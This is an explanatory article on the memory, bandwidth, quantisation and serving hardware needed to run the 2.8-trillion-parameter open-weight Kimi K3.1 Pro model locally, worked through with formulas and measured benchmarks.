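# Hardware Requirements for Running a Large AI System Locally: Memory, Storage, Power and What They Reveal

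## What running a large AI system locally involves

Running a large AI system locally means storing the model on a machine that its owner controls and keeps on their premises, and doing all of the model's computation there. Most people instead use AI through an app, and a company's data centre does the computation. Local operation is possible because some developers publish their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. According to *Open-weight models*, a tracking page from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, these include some of the world's most powerful systems.

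Downloading a large open-weight model takes a good internet connection and some time, but running it is harder. The best open-weight models are far too big for an ordinary computer, so being able to use them without someone else's service depends largely on having the right hardware.

### The model and its files

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters, plus a comparatively short program that combines them with the input text. The parameters hold what the model has learned. The files that contain them are called the weights, though people in the field use "weights" and "parameters" almost interchangeably. Someone who has the weights, the program and a suitable machine can run the model without further help from its developer.

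The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. To answer a question, it processes the question's tokens, produces one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 500-word answer takes about 670 of these rounds.

Training sets the model's parameters. The developer runs huge amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time. Inference is running the finished model with its parameters fixed. Training a leading model takes vastly more hardware than running one copy of it, but someone who downloads open weights needs hardware only for inference, because the developer has already done the training.

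### Accelerators and the three places data can sit

An ordinary processor can run a large model, but slowly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that most of the arithmetic in training and inference can run in parallel. An accelerator is a chip that does this parallel work very efficiently. Most accelerators are data-centre versions of the graphics card in a gaming computer, which does the same sort of arithmetic but has less memory and costs much less.

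A chip can only calculate with numbers that reach it, so where the weights are stored matters as much as the chip itself. They can be stored in three places, and the figures below are orders of magnitude for current equipment.

| Where the data sits | Typical amount | Reading speed, GB per second | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the accelerator's processor | Up to about 288 GB per accelerator | Thousands | Lost |
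| System memory (RAM) | Tens of GB in a laptop, up to several thousand in a server | Tens to hundreds | Lost |
| Storage (solid-state drives) | Thousands of GB | About ten | Kept |

Most consumer graphics cards use a cheaper type of fast memory instead of HBM. It does the same job, but the cards have much less of it, commonly 24 or 32 GB on the larger ones.

### A local model and a local program

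A program that answers questions on someone's computer may rely on a model running elsewhere. Willison (2026) gives an example in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On the day the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put its Kimi K3.1 Pro model online, twelve days before the weights became public, Willison typed one command into a terminal and got back a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. The command contained the address of Moonshot's server, an account key, the model's name and the request. All the heavy computation happened in a data centre.

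An old laptop could have done the same, since it only had to send and receive text. The user pays for each token, in this case $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. If the provider closes the account or the connection fails, the program stops working, and nothing on the laptop can take over.

The same software can use a local model or an online service, which makes auditing harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives instructions for starting the model on one's own server and sending it requests in the format that Moonshot's online service also accepts. The main difference is the address the requests go to. A chat program, or an agent that opens files and runs commands by itself, is therefore poor evidence of a local model. Disconnecting the machines from outside networks is a better test, because a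 local model will keep responding.

Running a model on rented servers is only partly local. Google Cloud has published a recipe for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on servers it rents to customers. The customer chooses the weights and needs as much hardware as a local owner would, but the hardware belongs to a company that can switch it off.

### The example model

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good model for worked examples because it is very large and close to the best. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses about 104 billion of them for any one token, and has a context window (the amount of text it can take into account at one time) of around one million tokens. That is about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a page of test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

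The gap between 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones comes from a design called mixture of experts. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model card for the predecessor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16, or under 2%, work on a given token. The active share of the parameters is higher, at 3.7%, because some parts of the model work on every token.

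A machine running Kimi K3.1 Pro needs room for all of the model's parameters, not only the 104 billion active ones, because the next token may go to different experts. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a smaller open-weight model. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters per token, yet its weights fill about 464 GB. The accelerator in the guide has 252 GB, so NVIDIA splits the model across two machines. As a rule, total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much work each token takes. Estimating the memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro from its active parameters would give a figure about 27 times too small.

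*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an Artificial Analysis index that tracks progress over time. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which nobody outside Anthropic can download, led overall with 368. Kimi was 93 days behind the first proprietary model to reach its score. For Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, the lag was 177 days. These lags count only publicly released models, so open-weight models may be further behind what the leading companies have in-house.

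Other measurements put Kimi closer to the front. Willison noted at the launch that it scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5, though a developer's tests of its own model warrant some caution. By either measure, someone with enough hardware can locally run a model that is at most a few months behind the public frontier.

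Most of the published hardware tests used Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. They are still a fair guide to K3.1 Pro, as long as its weights take up the same number of bits each. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, which changed the values of the parameters but left the total and active counts the same.

### Three installations and a small comparison

Three installations, from smallest to largest, cover the range from a hobbyist's room to a small data centre:

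- The desktop build has two consumer graphics cards and a lot of ordinary memory.
- The eight-accelerator server has eight accelerators of 288 GB each, or 2,304 GB of HBM in one machine.
- The 64-accelerator system is the minimum scale that Moonshot recommended for Kimi K3.

*Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist's desktop that runs Kimi K3 on two gaming cards and Optane, a type of Intel memory module that is slower than RAM. It is only loosely a desktop, since the memory is server equipment in an open PC case, with fans pointed at the modules. It produces 3.11 tokens per second, or about 140 words a minute. Moving nearly half of the model from Optane into RAM raised the speed by 41%, which gives some idea of how much the location of the weights matters.

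NVIDIA's guide describes running a frontier-scale model locally as keeping all the weights in the accelerators' own memory. The hobbyist's machine falls far short of that and still runs the model, so NVIDIA's condition is better read as a requirement for useful speed than for running the model at all. This distinction matters a good deal for oversight, because a regulator would be wrong to assume that nobody can run such a model without data-centre hardware, but much safer in assuming that nobody can run it fast.

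Normal professional use begins with a server of eight accelerators. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, names eight Nvidia B300 or eight AMD MI355X accelerators as the easiest way to run Kimi K3. AMD (2026) tested the AMD configuration and gives the size of the weights as about 1.56 terabytes, which leaves roughly 740 GB of the server's HBM for everything else. vLLM's developers write that the model "can barely fit" in a server of the Nvidia type, because a running model needs memory for more than its weights. TechNode reports that the Chinese company Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own accelerators.

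Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends "64 or more accelerators" for efficiency; this is not the minimum needed to run the model. When many accelerators share very fast connections, each can hold a few of the experts and serve a large number of users at once. That suits a company selling access to the model, but an office with twenty users does not need that capacity, and an estimate that starts from 64 will overstate the hardware it needs several times over.

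A small model with about 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, has about 15 GB of weights. They fit on one 24 GB gaming card with some room to spare. The example model has about 93 times as many parameters. Much casual talk about "running AI at home" refers to small models and is of very little use for estimating what a large one needs.

### Measuring the size of an installation

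Counting chips is a poor way to compare installations, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia accelerator of 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) sets out the calculation. Take the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

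H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a hundred count as 230. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent measures arithmetic but not memory, which limits its usefulness for inference. By Nvidia's specifications, the two gaming cards in the desktop build add up to about 0.3 of an H100-equivalent, yet the machine runs a 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

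Regulators care about the size of an installation because it makes a practical trigger for rules. They can count chips and measure electricity more easily than they can find out what a model is doing. One proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cover any connected group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, so the eight-accelerator server would be covered because of its memory alone.

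### The order of the estimate

A hardware estimate follows a fixed order because each step depends on earlier ones. Memory comes first because the model's weights must be held somewhere before it can run. Speed depends on where the weights are held and how quickly the processor can read them. Memory and speed together narrow the choice of machine to a desktop, a server or a rack. The machine and the model then determine how much storage the owner needs, and the machine determines the demand for electricity, cooling and backup power. Those figures are needed to judge what an overseer could notice and whom the hardware requirements would prevent from running the model.

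## How much memory the model needs

A memory estimate includes the weights, a working store called the key-value cache that grows with the length of the text, and an allowance for software and simultaneous users. The weights usually take the most memory and are the easiest part to calculate. People more often miscalculate the cache or misjudge what counts as one machine's memory.

### Step 1: the weights

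memory for the weights, in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. At 8 bits, a billion parameters take 1 GB, which is handy for mental arithmetic. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which gives:

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 TB |
| 8 | 2.8 TB |
| 4 | 1.4 TB |

A news report by 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the same 16-bit and 4-bit figures. But the 4-bit files that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 total 1.56 TB. The extra 160 GB is enough to keep the model from fitting on some servers.

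About half of the extra comes from the format itself, which is called MXFP4. It stores weights in groups of 32, and each group needs one more 8-bit number, called the scale, that all 32 weights share. The true cost is therefore 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The other half comes from parts of the model that Moonshot left at 16 bits. SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K3* page lists them from the model's configuration file, and they include the attention layers, the output layer, the vision component and the shared experts that work on every token. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, a page of compressed versions of the model, puts the remaining experts at 2,723 billion parameters, and the rest of the sum follows from the file sizes there:

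- experts: 2,723 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = about 1,446 GB
- everything else: about 57 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = about 115 GB
- total: about 1,560 GB

2% of the parameters take up 7% of the space. If a model's files are already online, their total size is a better figure than the formula's estimate. The formula is useful for checking someone else's number or estimating the size of a version that nobody has made yet.

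All of these parameters need to fit in memory. Each token uses only about 1,500 of K3's roughly 82,000 experts, counted across all layers, but over a long text the routing component chooses nearly every expert. When qtum counted the choices over roughly 120,000 tokens of mixed code, English and Chinese, only about one expert in 896 was never chosen. Use was very uneven, and in one layer the most used expert handled 57,948 tokens while the least used handled 52. A machine could fetch experts from a drive as each token needs them, but this is very slow.

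### Step 2: the key-value cache

A language model draws on the earlier tokens in a text through a mechanism called attention. In a standard design, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token. The key determines how strongly later tokens will draw on this one, and the value holds the information they receive. Neither changes after that, so the software keeps both in memory instead of recomputing them for each new token. For one conversation, this cache takes:

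cache, in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are attention units that work side by side within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each head's lists. A conventional model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

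or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 131,072 tokens, close to 100,000 words, then takes about 43 GB. Ten such conversations at once take 430 GB, which can easily exceed the memory for the weights of a model this size.

The configuration file that comes with a model's weights lists all these numbers, but they can mislead for newer designs. K3's file gives 93 layers, 96 key-value heads and a dimension of 128. With these values, the formula gives 4.6 MB per token, so a million-token conversation would need about three times as much memory as the weights. The real figure is about 27 KB per token, according to *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, another program for running models. The formula overestimates K3's cache by a factor of about 165.

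K3 saves most of this memory by keeping no entries for individual tokens in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. Each one, as vLLM's developers explain, has a block of numbers of fixed size and updates it with every new token. The blocks take about 430 MB per conversation, however long the text gets. The other 24 layers do keep an entry for every token, which preserves exact recall of the earlier text, but they compress the keys and values of all heads into one list of 576 numbers:

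576 numbers × 2 bytes × 24 layers = 27,648 bytes per token

That comes to 3.6 GB for 131,072 tokens and 29 GB for a full million.

On a server with several accelerators, the total can be higher. Models are usually split by giving each accelerator some of the heads in every layer. K3's compressed list serves all the heads together and cannot be split this way, so every accelerator holds a full copy, as LMSYS notes. With eight accelerators, the 3.6 GB conversation takes up 29 GB. Software can instead divide the cache by position in the text, so that each accelerator stores every eighth token. According to LMSYS, this gives about 7.9 times the capacity.

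问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse ones in K3.1 Pro, which makes long texts less demanding to process. vLLM also supports storing most of the cache in 8 or 4 bits per number. Using K3's figure of 27 KB per token for K3.1 Pro therefore probably overestimates the memory needed somewhat.

Storing the cache in 8-bit rather than 16-bit values halves its size for any model, usually with a small loss of accuracy. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) measured this loss on models with 4-bit weights. With one compression method, the model kept 97.0% of its original accuracy with a 16-bit cache and 95.3% with an 8-bit cache. With some other methods, switching to the 8-bit cache hardly reduced accuracy.

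### Step 3: software and simultaneous users

The program that runs the model also needs memory for intermediate results and for traffic between accelerators. This amount is hard to calculate with a formula, so operators set aside a share of memory for it. NVIDIA (2026) tested its own 4-bit version of K3 on eight 288 GB accelerators and let the program use 90% of their memory. vLLM's recipe for an older accelerator, the H200, allows 95%. For a first estimate, 90% is sensible, because running out of memory in the middle of a job is worse than leaving a little unused.

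The total cache is the cache for one conversation multiplied by the number of conversations the model is processing at once. That number is usually far below the number of people with an account. An office of twenty people who ask occasional questions may rarely have more than three requests running, but if each person leaves an agent working all afternoon, there will be at least twenty long requests running at once.

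NVIDIA's set-up accepts up to 32 requests at a time, each up to 196,608 tokens long. With an 8-bit cache, a request of that length takes about 2.7 GB on every accelerator, so 32 of them would need 87 GB. After the weights are loaded, each accelerator has only about 60 GB left within the 90%. The set-up can run 32 requests at once only because most are much shorter than the maximum. If 32 users all sent full-length requests, some would have to wait.

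### What fewer bits cost

If a model does not fit, the owner can buy more memory or store the weights in fewer bits. The second option, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. A 4-bit format has 16 codes, a 3-bit format has 8 and a 2-bit format has 4. In K3's format, each code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these, and the software multiplies that value by a scale shared by a group of weights. With a scale of 1/8, a weight of 0.23 becomes 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, and a weight of 0.60 becomes 4 × 1/8 = 0.50. These errors are big for single weights, but the model adds up thousands of products at a time and many of the errors cancel out.

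The timing of the rounding matters a great deal. Anyone with the weights can compress a finished model. qtum compressed K3 in under three hours, after an 11-hour run to measure which weights matter most. Only someone with the hardware and data for training can instead apply the rounding during training, so that the parameters adjust to work well after rounding. Moonshot did this for K3 during the later stages of training, according to its model card. The 1.56 TB files are therefore the full-quality model, and expanding them to 16 bits would take more than three times the memory and gain nothing.

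*What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compared the two approaches at 2 bits on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model scored 4.8% when compressed after training and 78.3% when trained for 2 bits.

Compressing a model to 4 bits after training usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, but the loss depends on the model and the task. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) tested models from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families and found little change on general tests and larger drops on hard reasoning. Larger models lost less accuracy, while Qwen3-4B dropped more than 4 points on a mathematics olympiad test. Converting a model from one 4-bit format to another may lose almost no accuracy. NVIDIA's version of K3 uses a different 4-bit format from Moonshot's and also reduces some attention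 weights to 8 bits, and it scored within one percentage point of the original on all six tests.

Compression can also do damage that scores don't show. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a 4-bit version of a coding agent can keep the same final score but solve problems by a different route, use its tools differently and fail in different ways. An owner who has tested an agent for safety at full precision should test it again after compressing it.

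At 3 bits, the measured loss in accuracy depends heavily on the kind of test. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) compressed the experts of Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, to 3 bits. Memory fell from 96.8 GB to 19.3 GB, while the average over eight standard tests fell only from 72.7 to 70.9. Reasoning models can lose much more. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), compression to 3 bits cut a model's MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its reasoning 4.5 times longer, from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. The longer reasoning uses up some of the memory that compression saved. On the conventional 80-layer model above, it would add about 6 GB of cache per conversation.

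In the Mixtral tests, the model chooses between given answers, which is easier for a compressed model than writing a long solution. *ProQuant* (2026) warns that such tests may not reflect how well a compressed model does practical work. For an agent or a reasoning model, the mathematics results are probably the better guide.

At 2 bits, losses are large even on the easier tests. Mixtral's average fell to 58.7, or 62.6 when the compression gave more bits to the experts that needed them most. *GEMQ* (2026) found a similar drop in the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite, from 64.2 to about 60 at 2.5 bits and to between 50 and 54 at 2 bits, depending on the method. Larger models lose less here too. *ThinkBit* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models for 2 bits and tested them on hard competition mathematics. The model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 41.4 to 12.3, and the one with 14 billion fell from 73.6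 to 57.7.

It would be tempting to conclude that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters hardly suffers at all, but nearly all of these studies used models with under 50 billion. K3 has also been through one round of rounding already. The best direct evidence comes from Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally*. Unsloth publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, and it measured how often each version's most likely next token matches that of the full model:

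| Version of Kimi K3 | Size | Same top token as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,560 GB | 100% |
| "2-bit", larger | 861 GB | 90.4% |
| "2-bit", smaller | 711 GB | 84.1% |
| "1-bit" | 594 GB | 78.9% |

Unsloth calls this accuracy, but agreement on 79% of tokens does not mean that 79% of answers are right. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a different word with the same meaning, but a long chain of reasoning has thousands of tokens, and a harmful mismatch could occur at any of them. Full test scores would show how often these versions answer correctly, but few exist, partly because the tests take so long. *GSQ* (2026) reports that evaluating Kimi K2.5, an earlier and smaller model, in the same file format was too slow to be practical.

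File size alone is a poor guide to quality at this level. qtum tried a cruder 1-bit format, which keeps only the sign of each weight and one scale per 128 weights, and the model became unusable. Unsloth found that another publisher's 619 GB version predicted text about 21 times worse than Unsloth's 594 GB version. qtum also made a smaller version by deleting the 64 least important of the 896 experts in each layer, with no measurable loss of quality. It tested this version on only about 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so the loss on other subjects could be larger.

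An auditor should therefore treat 1.56 TB as the memory K3 needs at full quality, and about 600 GB as the memory needed for something recognisably like K3. Between those figures, the owner accepts lower quality to use less hardware, and nobody has measured well how much quality is lost as memory is reduced.

### The fit test

The fit test checks whether the weights and cache fit in 90% of the machine's memory. The table shows the results for the 4-bit K3 files and for a small model with 30 billion parameters.

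| Model | Weights | Accelerators | Total memory | 90% of it | Left for the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,560 GB | 8 × 192 GB | 1,536 GB | 1,382 GB | None: fails |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | 1,560 GB | 8 × 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 2,074 GB | About 510 GB |
| 30 billion, 4 bits | 16 GB | 1 × 24 GB | 24 GB | 21.6 GB | About 5.6 GB |
| 30 billion, 4 bits | 16 GB | 1 × 32 GB | 32 GB | 28.8 GB | About 13 GB |
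| 30 billion, 8 bits | 30 GB | 1 × 32 GB | 32 GB | 28.8 GB | None: fails |

Eight 192 GB accelerators have 1,536 GB of memory in total, about 25 GB too little to load the full model. *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that runs the model for customers, makes the same point, and vLLM's developers give 16 as the minimum for this type of accelerator. The shortfall is small enough that a mix-up over units can hide it. Some pages give file sizes in GiB, which are 7% larger than GB. qtum lists the full model at 1,453.9 GiB, and someone who compares that with 1,536 GB will wrongly conclude that it fits with 80 GB to spare. The formula's round figure of 1.4 TB leads to the same mistake.

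Eight 288 GB accelerators have enough memory. Each holds 195 GB of weights, which leaves about 64 GB if the server uses 90% of the accelerator's memory. A conversation of 131,072 tokens takes about 3.8 GB on every accelerator, including spare copies of the fixed-size blocks, so the server can handle at most 16 such conversations at once. If the software divides the cache by position, the limit rises to about 95. Both limits are slightly high because intermediate results also use some of the 64 GB.

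At 4 bits, the small model fits on either gaming card, and the cache limits the text length. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of this size, has 48 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, so its cache needs about 0.1 MB per token. A 24 GB card has room for one conversation of about 57,000 tokens, and a 32 GB card has room for about 130,000. An estimate that counted only the weights would not show this difference.

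Counting only active parameters causes a far bigger error, making K3 seem to need 52 GB at 4 bits and fit on a single data-centre accelerator.

A model that fails the test may still run in a compressed version. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, too little for K3's original files, so vLLM's recipe connects two of them. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* fits the model on one server by compressing the experts to an average of 2.5 bits per weight. The weights then take up 965 GB, which leaves room for a conversation of about 700,000 tokens. QuantTrio gives no benchmark scores, however, so a buyer cannot tell how much quality is lost. System memory can also make up a shortfall, but the model then runs much more slowly.

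Memory in separate machines can't simply be added together, because an accelerator can read its own memory quickly but another machine's only through a network. The two H200 servers work because the operator gives each a different part of the model and connects them with a link fast enough to exchange results for every token. Sixty-six 24 GB gaming cards in 33 office computers total 1,584 GB, slightly more than K3's weights, but they fall short after the 10% reserve. Even if they had enough memory, an ordinary office network would make them very slow. An inventory should therefore record which accelerators share a fast connection as well as the total memory.

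Even within one server, memory cannot be treated entirely as a single pool. Some ways of dividing K3 store a full copy of its attention weights on every accelerator, and LMSYS puts each copy at 72 GB. With eight accelerators, the seven extra copies take 504 GB, almost exactly the amount that servers with 288 GB accelerators have left for the cache.

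## How fast the system runs and how much work it can do

A machine that can hold a model may still run it too slowly to be useful. With its weights on a fast solid-state drive, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need well over an hour to write a 500-word answer. An eight-accelerator server writes the same answer in about six seconds. Most of the difference comes from how quickly each machine can move the weights to its processor.

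### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two phases. The first, called prefill, processes the prompt. The machine has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process thousands of them in each pass through the weights, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition), or 208 billion operations for the example model. An H100 can do up to 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would be enough for about 9,600 prompt tokens per second.

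The second phase, decoding, is slower because the model can't start on a token before it has the previous one. For every token, the processor must fetch all the active weights again but does little arithmetic with each, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory.

vLLM's developers (2026) measured the gap with DeepSeek-R1, an older open-weight model. When the accelerators only had to read prompts, each processed 22,476 tokens per second. When they also had to write 1,000 tokens for every 2,000 they read, the rate fell to 3,072. This probably explains much of why Moonshot charges five times as much for output as for input.

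### The bandwidth ceiling

Since each new token requires one reading of the active weights, memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on the speed of a single stream of text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

K3's published files are only partly 4-bit, so the machine reads about 137 GB for each token. The 16 experts chosen for the token make up about 26 GB of that, and the 16-bit parts, which are used for every token, make up about 111 GB. The usual quick estimate assumes that all 104 billion of the example model's active parameters are stored at 4 bits, which gives only 52 GB.

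| Where the weights are | Bandwidth, GB per second | Ceiling if all weights are 4-bit (52 GB) | Ceiling for the published files (137 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solid-state drive | 7 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Desktop memory | 90 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| One accelerator | 8,000 | about 150 | about 58 |
| Eight accelerators | 64,000 | about 1,200 | about 470 |

The last two columns are in tokens per second. The row for one accelerator is only a unit of comparison, since no single accelerator can hold the model.

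The hobbyist's desktop build reaches 3.11 tokens per second, above the limit for desktop memory. This is possible because server boards read several memory modules at once, and the graphics cards can hold some of the weights that every token needs.

Compressing the always-used parts helps speed most. They are only 2% of the model's parameters but about four fifths of the 137 GB the machine reads for each token. Reducing them from 16 bits to 8 would save about 55 GB per token, more than twice what the machine reads for the experts.

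### Why real systems are slower

No machine sustains its advertised bandwidth. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) assumes 75% of peak memory bandwidth and 70% of peak arithmetic speed. Splitting the model causes a bigger loss. When eight accelerators share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they must combine the parts before any can continue. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. For a group of eight H100s, the paper's formula gives about 9 microseconds per exchange, plus 4 microseconds to start the next calculation.

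These delays are tiny, but K3 has 93 layers, so each token has to wait for 372 of them:

- reading the weights: 137 GB ÷ (64,000 GB per second × 0.75) = 2.9 milliseconds
- exchanges and starts: 372 × 13 microseconds = 4.8 milliseconds
- total: 7.7 milliseconds per token, or about 130 tokens per second

OpenZeka tested K3 on one server with eight Nvidia B300s and measured 9.5 milliseconds per token, or 105 tokens per second. The estimate is quite close, considering that it uses delay figures from an older chip. The estimate also suggests that the server spends more time coordinating than reading from memory. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the estimated time per token by only 1.4 milliseconds, or 18%, which fits Erdil's general finding of 20% or less.

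Adding accelerators speeds up a single answer only up to a point. Each accelerator has less data to read, but exchanges between them take longer as their number grows, and crossing from one server to another adds about 10 microseconds. Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reaches its top speed of 215 tokens per second on 14 H100s and would run slower on more.

Speculative decoding gets past the ceiling. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This works because the large model can check tokens in parallel, as it does when reading a prompt. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, Erdil's formula gives an average of about three tokens per pass. In OpenZeka's test, speculative decoding cut the time per token from 9.5 to 4.8 milliseconds. The gain shrinks as the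 server handles more simultaneous requests, and OpenZeka recommends switching speculative decoding off above 16.

### Serving many requests at once

While one user's token is being computed, most of the server's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Batching puts it to work. The processor fetches a weight once and applies it to the next token of every waiting request, so 20 users can share a single reading of the weights. For a conventional model on one accelerator, Erdil gives the time per step as the larger of two numbers:

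- reading time = bytes of weights ÷ bandwidth
- arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × requests ÷ operations per second

As long as reading takes longer, extra requests are free: total output rises and nobody's answer slows down. The two times are equal at

requests = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

For an H100 and 8-bit weights, this is 1 × 2,000 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.3 trillion), or about 300 requests.

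Memory for the cache usually runs out long before a GPU can serve 300 requests at once. A conventional 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each leaves about 10 GB free on an 80 GB H100. At 0.33 MB of cache per token, that holds about 30,000 tokens in total, or 100 tokens for each of 300 requests.

Mixture-of-experts models get less out of small batches, because different requests need different experts. If the routing component picks experts evenly and independently, Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch uses is

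share = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where b is the number of requests and s is the total number of experts divided by the number active per token. For K3, s is 896 ÷ 16 = 56. On the eight-accelerator server, this gives the following ceilings:

| Requests at once | Share of experts read | GB read per step | Tokens per second for each request | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 137 | 470 | 470 |
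| 8 | 13% | 305 | 210 | 1,700 |
| 64 | 68% | 1,100 | 58 | 3,700 |
| 256 | 99% | 1,540 | 41 | 10,600 |

K3 produces about 8 times as much output with 64 requests as with one, while a conventional model would produce 64 times as much. Each K3 user's answer therefore arrives at about an eighth of the speed it would with a single request. The slowdown from adding requests fades once the batch already uses nearly all the experts. Real batches should run a little faster than the table shows, since K3 uses some experts far more than others.

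With 64 short requests at once, OpenZeka measured a total of 1,760 to 1,860 tokens per second, about half the ceiling. Each user gets about 28 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read.

A system with 64 accelerators can place only 14 experts per layer on each chip and pool requests from many more users, so that each expert processes a reasonably large batch. This depends on fast links between the chips. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* compares a rack of 72 closely linked accelerators with a single server of similar chips. On the smaller Kimi K2.5, the rack's peak output per chip was 3.1 times higher.

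For long texts, memory matters more than links. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes two servers running the same DeepSeek model. The B300 server, with 50% more HBM than the B200 server, had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, compared with 22 million. With 384 agent sessions open, it still had 91% of the earlier text in its fast memory. The B200 server had only 73% with 196 sessions open, and had to fetch much of the rest from system memory. The cloud company CoreWeave saw a similar limit with K3 itself. On GB200 accelerators, output peaked at 16 simultaneous requests and dropped sharply beyond that, while the GB300, which has more memory, handled about twice as many.

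An operator therefore has to choose between fast answers and high total output. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro for each. Artificial Analysis measured the standard version at 77 tokens per second, and Willison notes that a "Highspeed" version runs two to three times faster for twice the price.

### From tokens to work

Three tokens per second is about 260,000 tokens a day, or 195,000 words. That is plenty of text for one person asking questions, though the waiting would be tedious. An AI agent needs far more, because it works in many small steps and sends the model its whole history at each one.

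Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software repairs. The average repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and nearly all of them were input tokens. The repairs with the highest and lowest token counts differed by about 7 million tokens. When the same repair was run several times, the highest count was typically twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest, so an estimate for any single task is very rough.

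Longer jobs use even more tokens. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology* describes 8,271 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They contain 3.41 million requests and 613 billion tokens, an average of 412 requests and 74 million tokens per session. In *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, the developer baarse describes using 3.3 billion tokens to reorganise one program.

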